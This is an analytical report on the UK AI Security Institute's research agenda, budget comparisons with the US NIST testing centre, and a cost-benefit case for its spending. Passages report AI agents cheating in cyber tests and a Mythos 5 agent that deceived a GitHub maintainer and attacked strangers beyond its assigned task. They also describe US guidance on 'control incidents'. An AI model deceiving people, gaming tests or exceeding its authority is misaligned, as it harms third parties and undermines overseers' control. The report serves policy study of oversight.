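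In 2023, the year the institute was founded, the UK government suggested that AISI might track whether AI could help to create more powerful AI, and warned that this could lead to rapid advances. Three years later, after the change of name, AISI's directors raised the same worry with the Prime Minister as a pressing problem.

In response to the letter, Burnham asked AISI to publish it, set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and made an international agreement on AI safety an aim of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street. He has proposed calling the agreement the Manchester Compact. No earlier AISI warning seems to have had as much visible political effect.

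The politics had changed by the time of the letter, so it does not show that the institute's concern was equally strong throughout. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that in September MPs questioned Burnham about AI after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A warning about loss of control was much less awkward for an official to write in November 2026 than in February 2025. The research from the spring and summer of 2025 is useful evidence because it shows that AISI was working on the problem before it became fashionable in government again.

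### What happened to the work on bias

In 2023, the UK government wanted AISI to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and suggested that the institute might develop tools for finding bias in training data. The government also mentioned ways for the public to contribute to decisions about how developers train models, and methods to stop personalised assistants from showing people only what they already agree with. None of the six areas in the 2025 agenda includes these plans.

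The exclusion applied only to bias, discrimination and freedom of speech, and other parts of the old work on society continued. In April 2026 AISI published a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and in June it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Work on privacy also continued, with an international testing exercise in July 2025 that covered the leakage of sensitive information by AI agents.

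Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new approaches to bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. These programmes focused mainly on how organisations use AI, whereas AISI examines the most capable models, often before release.

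The government has since abolished that department as well. Its responsibilities went to the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page, which does not specify who received the work on bias. Verdict reported that the culture department took over online safety, misinformation and disinformation, but an unfair recruitment tool is a different kind of problem. As of early December 2026, nobody outside government can easily tell which minister is responsible for bias in frontier models.

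There is a good case for leaving bias out of AISI's research. A university can test a public chatbot for discrimination without the secret knowledge that some tests of weapons or cyber attacks require. AISI has limited staff, and a researcher who spends a year on bias in career advice can't spend it on self-replication. Bias is also a politically divisive subject, and an institute that appeared to decide which opinions a chatbot may express could lose the trust it needs to work on less partisan dangers.

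The main argument on the other side is that AISI can test many models before they are released. Outside researchers usually have to wait until a model is public, when millions of people may already be using it. AISI could check, for example, whether a model gives different medical advice to patients who differ only in race, without having to rule on political opinions. A small programme of such checks, run by a partner university on AISI's systems, might have cost little and avoided most of the controversy.

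The exclusion also shows how easily a minister can change what AISI works on. Kyle removed a subject from its remit in a speech, without a vote in Parliament. He kept loss of control in the remit, but another minister could remove it in the same way, so AISI's current focus on catastrophic risk depends on the people in charge continuing to support it.

### Signs of a narrower focus

Cyber security dominates AISI's public assessments of individual models. In 2026 it published cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and the two GPT-6 Astra models, but no comparable assessment of how much any of them would help someone make a biological weapon. About ten of the 72 later blog posts are mainly about cyber security, and several others describe behaviour that staff found during cyber tests.

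This partly reflects what is easy to measure and safe to publish. A computer can check whether an agent has broken into a simulated network, and AISI can report the success rate without teaching anyone how to break in. Both are usually harder in biology. Cyber tests also serve the research on loss of control, because they produced much of the evidence on cheating and unsanctioned attacks.

Cyber attacks vary greatly in how much harm they do, and AISI's cyber research covers both attacks on critical national infrastructure and the growth of profitable cybercrime. An attack that shuts down a power grid could be catastrophic, while a wave of ordinary ransomware would be expensive and distressing but far less harmful. AISI's public results mostly measure hacking skill, which both kinds of attack require, so they don't show which kind its staff are most concerned about.

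Some of the other work has little to do with catastrophe. The criminal misuse team built a set of requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without alerting a company's auditors. Staff reworded the requests many times and put them to various models, and another AI model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that this measured only whether models complied with single written requests. It did not measure whether the answers would make a criminal more successful. A better test would still be about fraud and similar crimes, which do damage but don't threaten a whole society.

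The February 2026 pilot study of workplace productivity is even further from the institute's original purpose. It fits the part of the agenda on how AI could disrupt the labour market, but an economics department could have done it equally well. One study of this kind in almost two years is not much of a distraction, but such work would become one if the Cabinet Office, which now leads on the use of AI across the civil service, began to treat AISI as a convenient source of experts on office software.

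The blog contains little evidence of AISI's work on biological risk. Only two of the 72 later posts are in the "Chem-Bio" category, and both appeared on the same day in October 2026. The biology results in the Trends Report of December 2025 show that the small number of posts does not mean AISI had almost given up on biological risk.

Because of AISI's secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether this work has grown or shrunk since the renaming, or how good it is. Without helping anyone build a weapon, AISI could publish basic facts such as how many people work on biology, how many models they tested in a year and how often a developer changed something as a result. MPs with security clearance could examine the rest in private.

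## What does the United States pay for instead, and how large is the difference?

For the 2026 financial year, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science. Up to $10 million of this was for the US centre, which tests frontier models and is the American body most like AISI. AISI therefore gets eight or nine times as much as the centre, but only about one and a half times what Congress set aside for all of NIST's AI work. Neither comparison includes spending by American energy laboratories, armed forces, intelligence agencies or science funders.

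### What Congress provided for 2026

The 2026 US financial year began in October 2025, but Congress did not settle NIST's budget for it until January 2026, after a government shutdown. The President had proposed large cuts to the science agencies. Both parties rejected most of them, and the bill passed 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

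The agreement sets a minimum for NIST's AI work ("no less than" $55 million) and a maximum for the centre's part of it ("up to" $10 million). Congress protected the measurement work more firmly than the testing of frontier models, because NIST could give the centre less than $10 million without breaking the agreement but could not cut its AI work as a whole below $55 million.

Other sources give slightly different figures for the centre. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts its funding at $11 million before any increase. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. The figures may differ because the centre has some money besides the sum in the agreement, but neither source breaks its figure down.

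All these sums are small next to NIST's total 2026 budget of $1,847 million. The $55 million minimum for AI is about 3% of that budget. The same budget includes $663 million for projects that members of Congress picked themselves, about 12 times the AI minimum.

### What does the larger part buy?

If the centre gets its full $10 million, at least $45 million remains for the rest of NIST's AI work, much of which is measurement science. The centre also described its own work on measurement science when it was still called CAISI, so the two sums don't correspond exactly to safety testing and measurement.

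One NIST publication, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model before they interpret a score. A simple example shows why. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 700 of the 1,000 answers right. If each answer is independent evidence, the standard error of the 70% score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

But a model may give the same answer to a question every time. The repeats then add nothing, and the evaluator really has only 100 pieces of evidence about how the model would do on similar questions:

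√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

A rival that scored 75% would look clearly better under the first calculation, but under the second the difference could easily be due to chance. A company choosing a product and a government judging a dangerous model both need to know which calculation is right.

NIST's list of AI news covers a range of other work. The agency has reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and drafted a guide to using AI in cyber security reporting. A testbed launched in July 2026 evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers cannot see and so cannot train on. NIST researchers have also built an AI model that finds safe ways out of a burning building, and used machine learning to study new materials. These last two projects have little to do with the risks of AI itself. The list doesn't show which projects the $55 million pays for.

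Businesses and safety groups both want NIST to do more. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked the House for more money for NIST and the centre (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the software company Workday and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. They agree because buyers and regulators both need tests they can trust.

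Some basic measurement problems remain unsolved. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester would have to examine every step to find any serious mistake the agent made along the way. AISI faced the same problem when it looked for cheating in its cyber tests.

### What does the US centre do with its share?

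The centre is the American government's main point of contact for companies that want a model tested. Its evaluations are unclassified, and it had done more than 40 by May 2026. It has published only a few, and all its recent public assessments of individual models have been of Chinese models.

Some of the results concern trade and political influence rather than severe risks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the Chinese company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The centre also warned about censorship in the models and the rapid spread of Chinese AI around the world. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, describes that model as the most capable from China when it was released. An assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in spring 2026.

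The assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. NIST reports that the model would help with cyber attacks and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. The model also seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards anyway.

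The centre's job includes promoting American AI and assessing Chinese competitors, which could bias its findings. However, it gave GLM-5.2 credit for resisting attacks, and AISI, which has no such job, has also found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The centre also has a practical reason to focus on Chinese models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and publish test results, while American companies share unreleased models in confidence. Even so, the American public learns more from its own government about Chinese models than about the American models it mostly uses, and it can learn more about the American ones from AISI.

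The centre's official list of "demonstrable risks" leaves out loss of control, but the centre works on it. On 16 October 2026, it published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instructions. Its partners were the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the main term, "control incident", as a case where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's rules or controls, including unwritten ones. This differs from an ordinary cyber incident, which targets an AI system or some other computer, because the AI system is the source. If an agent follows hidden instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so this would not count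 as a control incident.

The Mythos 5 agent that deceived a GitHub maintainer in AISI's July test would probably meet this definition, because AISI had given it a hacking task but not told it to attack strangers. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a set-up. They recommend giving an agent only the access it needs and sending its internet traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved sites. AISI adopted similar controls after its own incident. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows that the American centre now treats misbehaving agents as a real problem, whatever its official list of risks includes.

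### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The clearest example of both countries funding the same work is their joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results on 23 July 2026.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the first test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. This test used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The second test was "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the main results.

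| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress in "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | 28.5 steps | 17 steps | 11 steps |

Kimi K3 was much weaker than the American models and somewhat better than GLM-5.2. Its average of 17 steps hides an important result, though, because it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could try seven times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once:

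1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%.

One success in ten attempts is too little evidence to conclude that the success rate is 10%, and nobody defended the simulated network. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

The gap between the models may also be smaller for a real criminal than in the table. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal may prefer it to a stronger model that refuses to help.

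The US centre added an analysis of how American and Chinese models have improved at cyber tasks since early 2025. It used an Elo scale, the rating system from chess. Each 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. Models from both countries have improved, but the Chinese ones have consistently been behind. Such comparisons are part of the centre's mandate, and they are also useful to AISI, which wants to know how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

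### What could change in 2027?

NIST plans to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. Gates and Szakal list the purposes as faster AI innovation, wider use of American AI abroad and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", as well as tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The centre would also study Chinese models. At least some of the extra money would therefore go to commercial aims, but the plan doesn't include the amount.

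The same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The centre's extra $17 million equals about 15% of that cut. NIST said it would protect AI, along with fields such as quantum science and cyber security. But the centre draws on the measurement experts in those laboratories, so the cuts could still harm its work.

The House's draft would give NIST $1,299.8 million, compared with the $854 million the President requested. Nearly all of the difference comes from a programme for small manufacturers and from projects that members of Congress picked. The laboratories would get $725.4 million, slightly less than the President requested for them. These totals do not determine how much the centre would receive. In mid-June, NIST's officials had figures from the House but none from the Senate.

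The 2027 financial year began on 1 October 2026, but in November the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, so the increase had apparently not taken effect. The $28 million is best treated as a request until Congress approves it and NIST can spend it.

IFP thinks even that would be too little. It estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the White House's AI Action Plan. At $1.34 to the pound, that is about £63 million, almost exactly what Britain spends on AISI. IFP is campaigning for a larger centre, so its estimate may be too high, but Britain's spending suggests that it is not absurd.

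Other proposals would establish the centre in law, including the House Science Committee's text from June, which would not guarantee it any money. Congress authorises programmes and funds them in separate laws, so a bill could authorise, say, $100 million a year and the centre might still receive $10 million.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals more with companies' duties than with the centre's budget. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November to expand safety incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

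Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses. They have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's links with industry, which could help the centre, but finding $84 million would be much harder.

### The centre's troubles in 2026

Besides its money problems, the centre lost two directors. The White House forced out the first in April, and his successor resigned in July. The first had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he lost the job because of the administration's feud with that company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

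According to the same June story, the centre's public assessments became rarer because Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing them while the government carried out a new executive order on testing AI models. They also told it to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued to test models for the government.

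The halt was partial, because the centre published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. In mid-November, that was still the latest assessment of a single model on NIST's news list. The centre could still publish advice on methods, as it did with its October guidance on incidents and its November draft on measuring uplift. The public mainly lost results about particular models, which are the hardest for anyone else to supply.

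AISI has shown that a government can publish success rates and trends without publishing instructions. Keeping some results secret may still be reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But a general halt is hard to justify on these grounds, especially when it covers open-weight models, which hostile governments can test themselves.

The White House had been taking more control of the centre since the spring. CNA reported that in about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help run it. By October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the President replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information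 officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross was one of the two people who were to supervise the transferred officials, and left within weeks of the plan becoming public.

Officials and companies disagree about the centre's role. OpenAI wanted it to have more money and responsibility. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked why government testers are needed if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit what the evaluators it hires see, or stop using them. The centre also depends on the companies' consent, but they don't pay its staff.

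Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government in 2026, when AISI joined the Cabinet Office. AISI has since published its investigation of Mythos 5, its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and its directors' warning to the Prime Minister. A testing body can therefore still publish its work when it is close to political leaders, though they can silence it more easily.

### How large is the difference?

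The size of the difference depends on which US funding figure is used. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound. AISI's budget was £66 million in the UK financial year that ended in March 2026 and is £60 million in the current one. The US fiscal year overlaps with both.

| Question | British sum | American sum | British sum as a multiple of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do the two testing bodies get? | £66m ($88m) | $10m | 8.8 |
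| The same, with AISI's current budget | £60m ($80m) | $10m | 8.0 |
| How does AISI compare with all of NIST's AI work? | £66m ($88m) | $55m | 1.6 |
| What if the centre gets its planned increase? | £60m ($80m) | $28m | 2.9 |
| How much do the two countries spend on measurement of every kind? | £140m ($187m) | $844m | 0.2 |

The first two rows are the right ones to compare when judging how many models each body can test, because a thorough test costs about the same in either country. The Associated Press compared them and put the centre's allocation at about an eighth of AISI's budget. If IFP's $15 million is the better figure for the centre, AISI's budget is still between five and six times as large.

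The third row is suited to comparing how much each country spends on understanding AI systems through a public technical body. AISI develops evaluation methods as well as testing models, so comparing it only with the centre is unfair. But the $55 million also covers work that has no equivalent at AISI. It is also a minimum, so the true ratio may be below 1.6.

The last row compares NIST's laboratories with Britain's National Measurement System, which is to receive £558 million over four years. America spends about four and a half times as much as Britain on measurement in general. Both countries spend more on general measurement than on testing frontier models, though the ratio is much higher in America. AISI's budget therefore doesn't show that Britain has chosen to study risk instead of funding measurement, as America does.

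The difference is larger per person. Britain has about 70 million people and the United States about 340 million, so £66 million is about $1.26 per person in Britain, while $10 million is about 3 cents per person in the United States. These figures are some indication of political priorities, but they don't measure how well either country can test a model, because a larger population doesn't require proportionally more tests.

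AISI's extra £120 million could widen the gap. If the government spreads it evenly over three years, AISI will have £100 million ($134 million) a year. That would be more than 13 times the centre's current $10 million and nearly five times the planned $28 million.

Money is only one of the differences between the two bodies.

| | AISI | The US centre | The rest of NIST's AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
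| Money | £60m in 2026/27, plus a share of £120m | Up to $10m in 2026; NIST wants $28m in 2027 | At least $45m in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press | Spread across NIST's laboratories |
| Mandate | Severe risks from advanced AI, including loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models; American competitiveness | Measurement methods, benchmarks and voluntary standards |
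| Published tests | Mostly combined results, with cyber results for several American models and Kimi K3 | Since 2025, mainly Chinese models | Methods and testbeds more than verdicts on models |
| Outside grants | Three programmes worth about £36m, partly private money | None in its published mandate | Not a main purpose of the AI money |

The centre's budget severely limits how many people it can employ. If each person costs £200,000 ($268,000) a year, $10 million pays for 37 people and leaves nothing for computing. The planned increase to $28 million would pay for about 104 people, roughly as many as AISI's technical staff, and could change what the centre is able to do.

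The Alignment Project has £27 million for grants, partly from companies and spread over up to two years, which is more than three times the annual allocation of NIST's centre. The centre has no comparable programme, so an American mathematician who wants public money to work on alignment would have to look elsewhere in the government.

### Does American money outside NIST change the answer?

The United States may pay for similar work through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most sciences. Its 2026 budget is $8.75 billion, of which $7.2 billion is for research, according to Federal Budget IQ. AISI's current budget exceeds the US centre's by about $70 million, a gap the NSF would close if it spent 1% of its research money on the kinds of work AISI does.

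The budget doesn't show whether it spends that much. Most of its money has nothing to do with AI, and a grant for making AI systems more accurate might or might not help with catastrophic risk. But the calculation shows that the centre's $10 million is a poor guide to total US spending on AI safety.

Congress also gave the NSF $30 million for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing. The British government has committed £1 billion to expanding its similar AI Research Resource. Britain seems more generous here, though its sum covers several years and the $30 million is for one.

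The Energy Department's spending on AI risk is harder to assess. Its national laboratories have supercomputers and, in some cases, decades of experience with nuclear weapons, so they can examine risks that a small civilian office could not. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST signed an agreement with the department's Office of Science in August 2026. The agreement supports the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. The mission is mainly about using AI, so not all its money should count as spending on AI risk.

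Defence and intelligence agencies are also involved. The NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the October guidance, and the US centre's mandate requires it to develop tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Because the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, any classified tests of what AI could do for a weapons programme would fall to these agencies. Their spending on such work is probably secret or part of much larger programmes. It could plausibly be many times the centre's budget, but nobody can tell from NIST's figures.

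Britain also spends money outside AISI. The intelligence agency GCHQ and the defence ministry's laboratory have relevant expertise, and ARIA is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. A fair comparison of the two governments would include all of this, and would probably favour the United States more than a comparison of AISI with the centre does, because American defence and science budgets are so large.

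The centre's budget may also become a less reliable guide to US spending on severe AI risks over time. A White House memo on national security, published in June 2026, named security officials in its section on AI threats and did not mention the centre. If testing moves to the security agencies, the United States could spend more on these risks while the centre's budget, the only one the public can easily check, stays at $10 million.

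## Is this spending justified if catastrophic risk from AI is small?

Most of AISI's work would probably be worth paying for even if AI never threatened a catastrophe, because AISI costs little compared with the damage that ordinary cyber attacks already do. The main exception is theoretical research on alignment, which matters most if companies build AI systems that people cannot supervise. Money spent on either kind of work is wasted if nobody acts on the findings.

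### How much harm would AISI have to prevent?

AISI cost £66 million in 2025/26. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it helps to protect Britain against a loss of £10 billion. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by

£66 million / £10 billion = 0.66 percentage points,

for example from 2% to 1.34%.

Whether the spending is justified depends heavily on the size of the potential loss. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost Britain about £1.9 billion, as ITPro reported. A successful attack on critical infrastructure could be much worse. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, cited an official 2022 estimate that such an attack could add about £30 billion to government borrowing (Rigby (2026), in *Cybercrime*). Borrowing isn't the same as economic damage, but the figure gives some idea of the scale.

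The answer also depends on whether anyone acts on the findings, because findings alone don't reduce risk. If a finding leads to action only half the time, each action has to reduce risk by twice as much to justify the same spending. The table gives the reduction in yearly risk that action would have to achieve, in percentage points.

| Size of the loss | Somebody always acts | Somebody acts half the time | Somebody acts one time in ten |
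|---|---|---|---|
| £1.9 billion | 3.5 | 6.9 | 35 |
| £10 billion | 0.66 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| £30 billion | 0.22 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| £1 trillion | 0.0066 | 0.013 | 0.066 |

If people usually ignored AISI's warnings, it could hardly justify its budget by preventing one attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover. If a disaster would cost £1 trillion, almost any effect AISI had on it would justify the budget. That argument should make readers suspicious, because anyone can justify almost any budget by imagining a large enough disaster.

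A safer calculation leaves out catastrophe. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (DSIT, 2025) estimates that significant attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. AISI would cover its costs if it reduced that sum by 0.45%. This seems achievable, but nobody has shown that AISI has done it, and the calculation should count only reductions that developers and other agencies would not have achieved without AISI.

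Action is probably more likely now, since the 2026 Budget included £154 million for stronger cyber defences, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). But James Mackay, chief executive of the security company MetaCompliance, told the magazine that recent flaws in PHP had left IT leaders under "mounting pressure" to patch their systems. A warning about future AI models won't help a hospital much if it can't install the patches it already needs.

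### Why a test can be useful to both sceptics and pessimists

Information is valuable when it can change a decision. Suppose ministers can buy defences for £200 million that would certainly prevent a £10 billion loss, but they don't know whether a new model is dangerous. If it is, there is a 10% chance of the loss, so the expected loss is £1 billion. If it isn't, there is no risk. With a perfect test, they would buy the defences only if the model was dangerous.

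| Ministers' estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Accept the risk | £10m | £2m | £8m |
| 10% | Accept the risk | £100m | £20m | £80m |
| 50% | Buy the defences | £200m | £100m | £100m |
| 99% | Buy the defences | £200m | £198m | £2m |

All the figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Ministers who start with an estimate of 10% gain because the test may reveal a danger they would have ignored, while those who start at 50% gain because it may save them from buying defences they don't need. In this example, the test is worth more than £66 million for any starting estimate between about 8% and 67%.

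People who are nearly certain that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe gain little from testing, because the results would rarely change what they do. So testing can be worth funding whether the estimated risk is low or high, but not at every estimate. In practice, the value of a set of tests also rises with the number of decisions it can inform and falls with how often its results are wrong.

### Which parts of the portfolio depend on the estimate?

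| Part of the portfolio | Use if catastrophic risk is small | Use if it is large | Dependence on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Prepare businesses and hospitals for better attacks | Prepare critical infrastructure | Low |
| Safeguard checks | Make fraud and other crime harder | Make weapons development harder | Low |
| Grants for resilience | Prevent failures in finance, health and energy | Limit the damage from a major attack | Low |
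| Tests of misbehaviour, and research on control | Stop agents from cheating or exceeding their authority | Detect and contain systems that resist people | Medium |
| Biology and chemistry tests | Few everyday uses | Show whether a model would help someone make a weapon | High |
| Alignment theory | Few uses soon | May be needed for systems that people can't supervise | High |

The case for spending on biological risks depends on a different risk estimate from the case for spending on alignment theory. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control may still worry that a terrorist could use it to make a pathogen.

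The spending that depends most on expecting very capable systems is for alignment research, and it is fairly small. The Alignment Project has £27 million, some of it from companies. If researchers spend that over two years, it comes to £13.5 million a year, equal to about a fifth of AISI's 2025/26 budget. AISI also employs its own alignment researchers, whose cost is not public. A sceptic who thought alignment research was worthless could still support most of AISI's other spending.

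### Sceptics who still want the evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment "the most speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question.

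Narayanan and Kapoor support more research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and early warning systems, which they think would help however AI develops. AISI provides some of each, so their view is a good argument for paying for measurements.

They would be less happy with the break-even calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The calculation gives the reduction in risk that would justify the spending, so nobody has to choose a starting probability. But somebody still has to judge whether AISI achieves that reduction, and for a £1 trillion loss that judgement would be little better than a guess. This objection applies much less to the version based on ordinary cyber attacks.

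Narayanan and Kapoor also think researchers pay too much attention to what models can do and too little to how criminals use them. This is a fair criticism of AISI's published work. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. They want governments to use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids, and to screen synthetic biology orders.

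They are confident about misalignment partly because they expect a system that misunderstood its instructions to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. That works only if someone watches the minor jobs closely enough to notice the failures. In July 2026 AISI shut down its misbehaving agents, but only after they had targeted strangers.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a more basic objection. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and argues that this would produce systems that can do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. If this is right, institutions that adapt over decades will be too slow.

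The two sides nevertheless agree about much of what AISI does. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They all want governments to build the expertise to evaluate models, and they support independent audits, investment in alignment research, and methods of control that work even if alignment fails. A few writers can't speak for the whole field, but they disagree so much about the future that their agreement here is good evidence that people can support testing without expecting catastrophe.

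### Should the money go to harms that already exist?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites an article titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Narayanan and Kapoor argue more carefully that if AI is a normal technology, then discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

The break-even calculation doesn't answer these critics. A programme that returns £1.10 for every pound passes that test, but the government should still prefer one that returns £3. Justifying AISI's budget would require showing that the money does more good there than elsewhere, and nobody has published that comparison.

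However, moving the money would achieve less than the critics might hope. Job losses and inequality are mainly matters for tax, welfare and employment law, where £66 million is a tiny sum. AISI's work on crime and cyber attacks already deals with present harms. The critics have a stronger case on discrimination, which ministers told AISI not to work on.

### What if tests can't show that a model is safe?

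*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can improve the science of AI, help society prepare, and give governments shared evidence for decisions, but that it is very hard to use them to argue that a system is safe. Both sides in Asterisk also expect evaluations to often miss misalignment.

Suppose that the test in the earlier example misses half of all dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. It still helps ministers who start at 10%, but its value falls from £80 million to £40 million, which is less than AISI costs.

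The test is worthless to ministers who start with a 50% estimate that the model is dangerous. If it finds nothing, that estimate falls only to one in three, which leaves an expected loss of about £333 million, so they should still buy the defences. A policy of skipping the defences whenever the test finds nothing has an expected cost of £300 million, compared with £200 million for buying them without testing.

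An unreliable test can do harm when people treat it as a certificate of safety. This is an objection to misusing tests more than to funding them, and AISI has always refused to certify models. But ministers and companies may still take a clean result as permission to go ahead, and AISI can't fully prevent that by adding caveats.

### Would general measurement do more good?

Someone who cares mainly about reliable products could argue that Britain should give the money to its measurement laboratories. Better measurement methods help every hospital or bank that buys an AI system, even if catastrophic risk is small. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for treating AI evaluation as a public good, with publicly funded institutes similar to NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. It also proposes legal protection for these institutes from the companies whose systems they evaluate.

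But this is a weak argument against AISI. The same paper recommends that these institutes develop tests for frontier models, recruit expert evaluators and report regularly, and AISI already does much of this. The paper also recommends that funding keep pace with improvements in the models. A difficult test can quickly become too easy for new models, as AISI found with Zero Energy, so keeping tests useful may cost more each year.

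General methods can't replace tests of particular models. A better formula for the uncertainty in a test score is useful only if someone has the staff and model access to produce the score. Britain already spends more on general measurement than on AISI, so moving AISI's money there would probably lose more than it gained. The argument for making AISI legally independent is stronger, because ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament.

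### Should far more go to alignment?

Some economists think current spending is much too low. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they judge safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones then allows for the possibility that spending does not work very well.

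Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even at that price, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. These estimates give no weight to future generations.

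One percent of Britain's GDP is about £29 billion a year, more than 400 times AISI's budget. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure for the right level of spending, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

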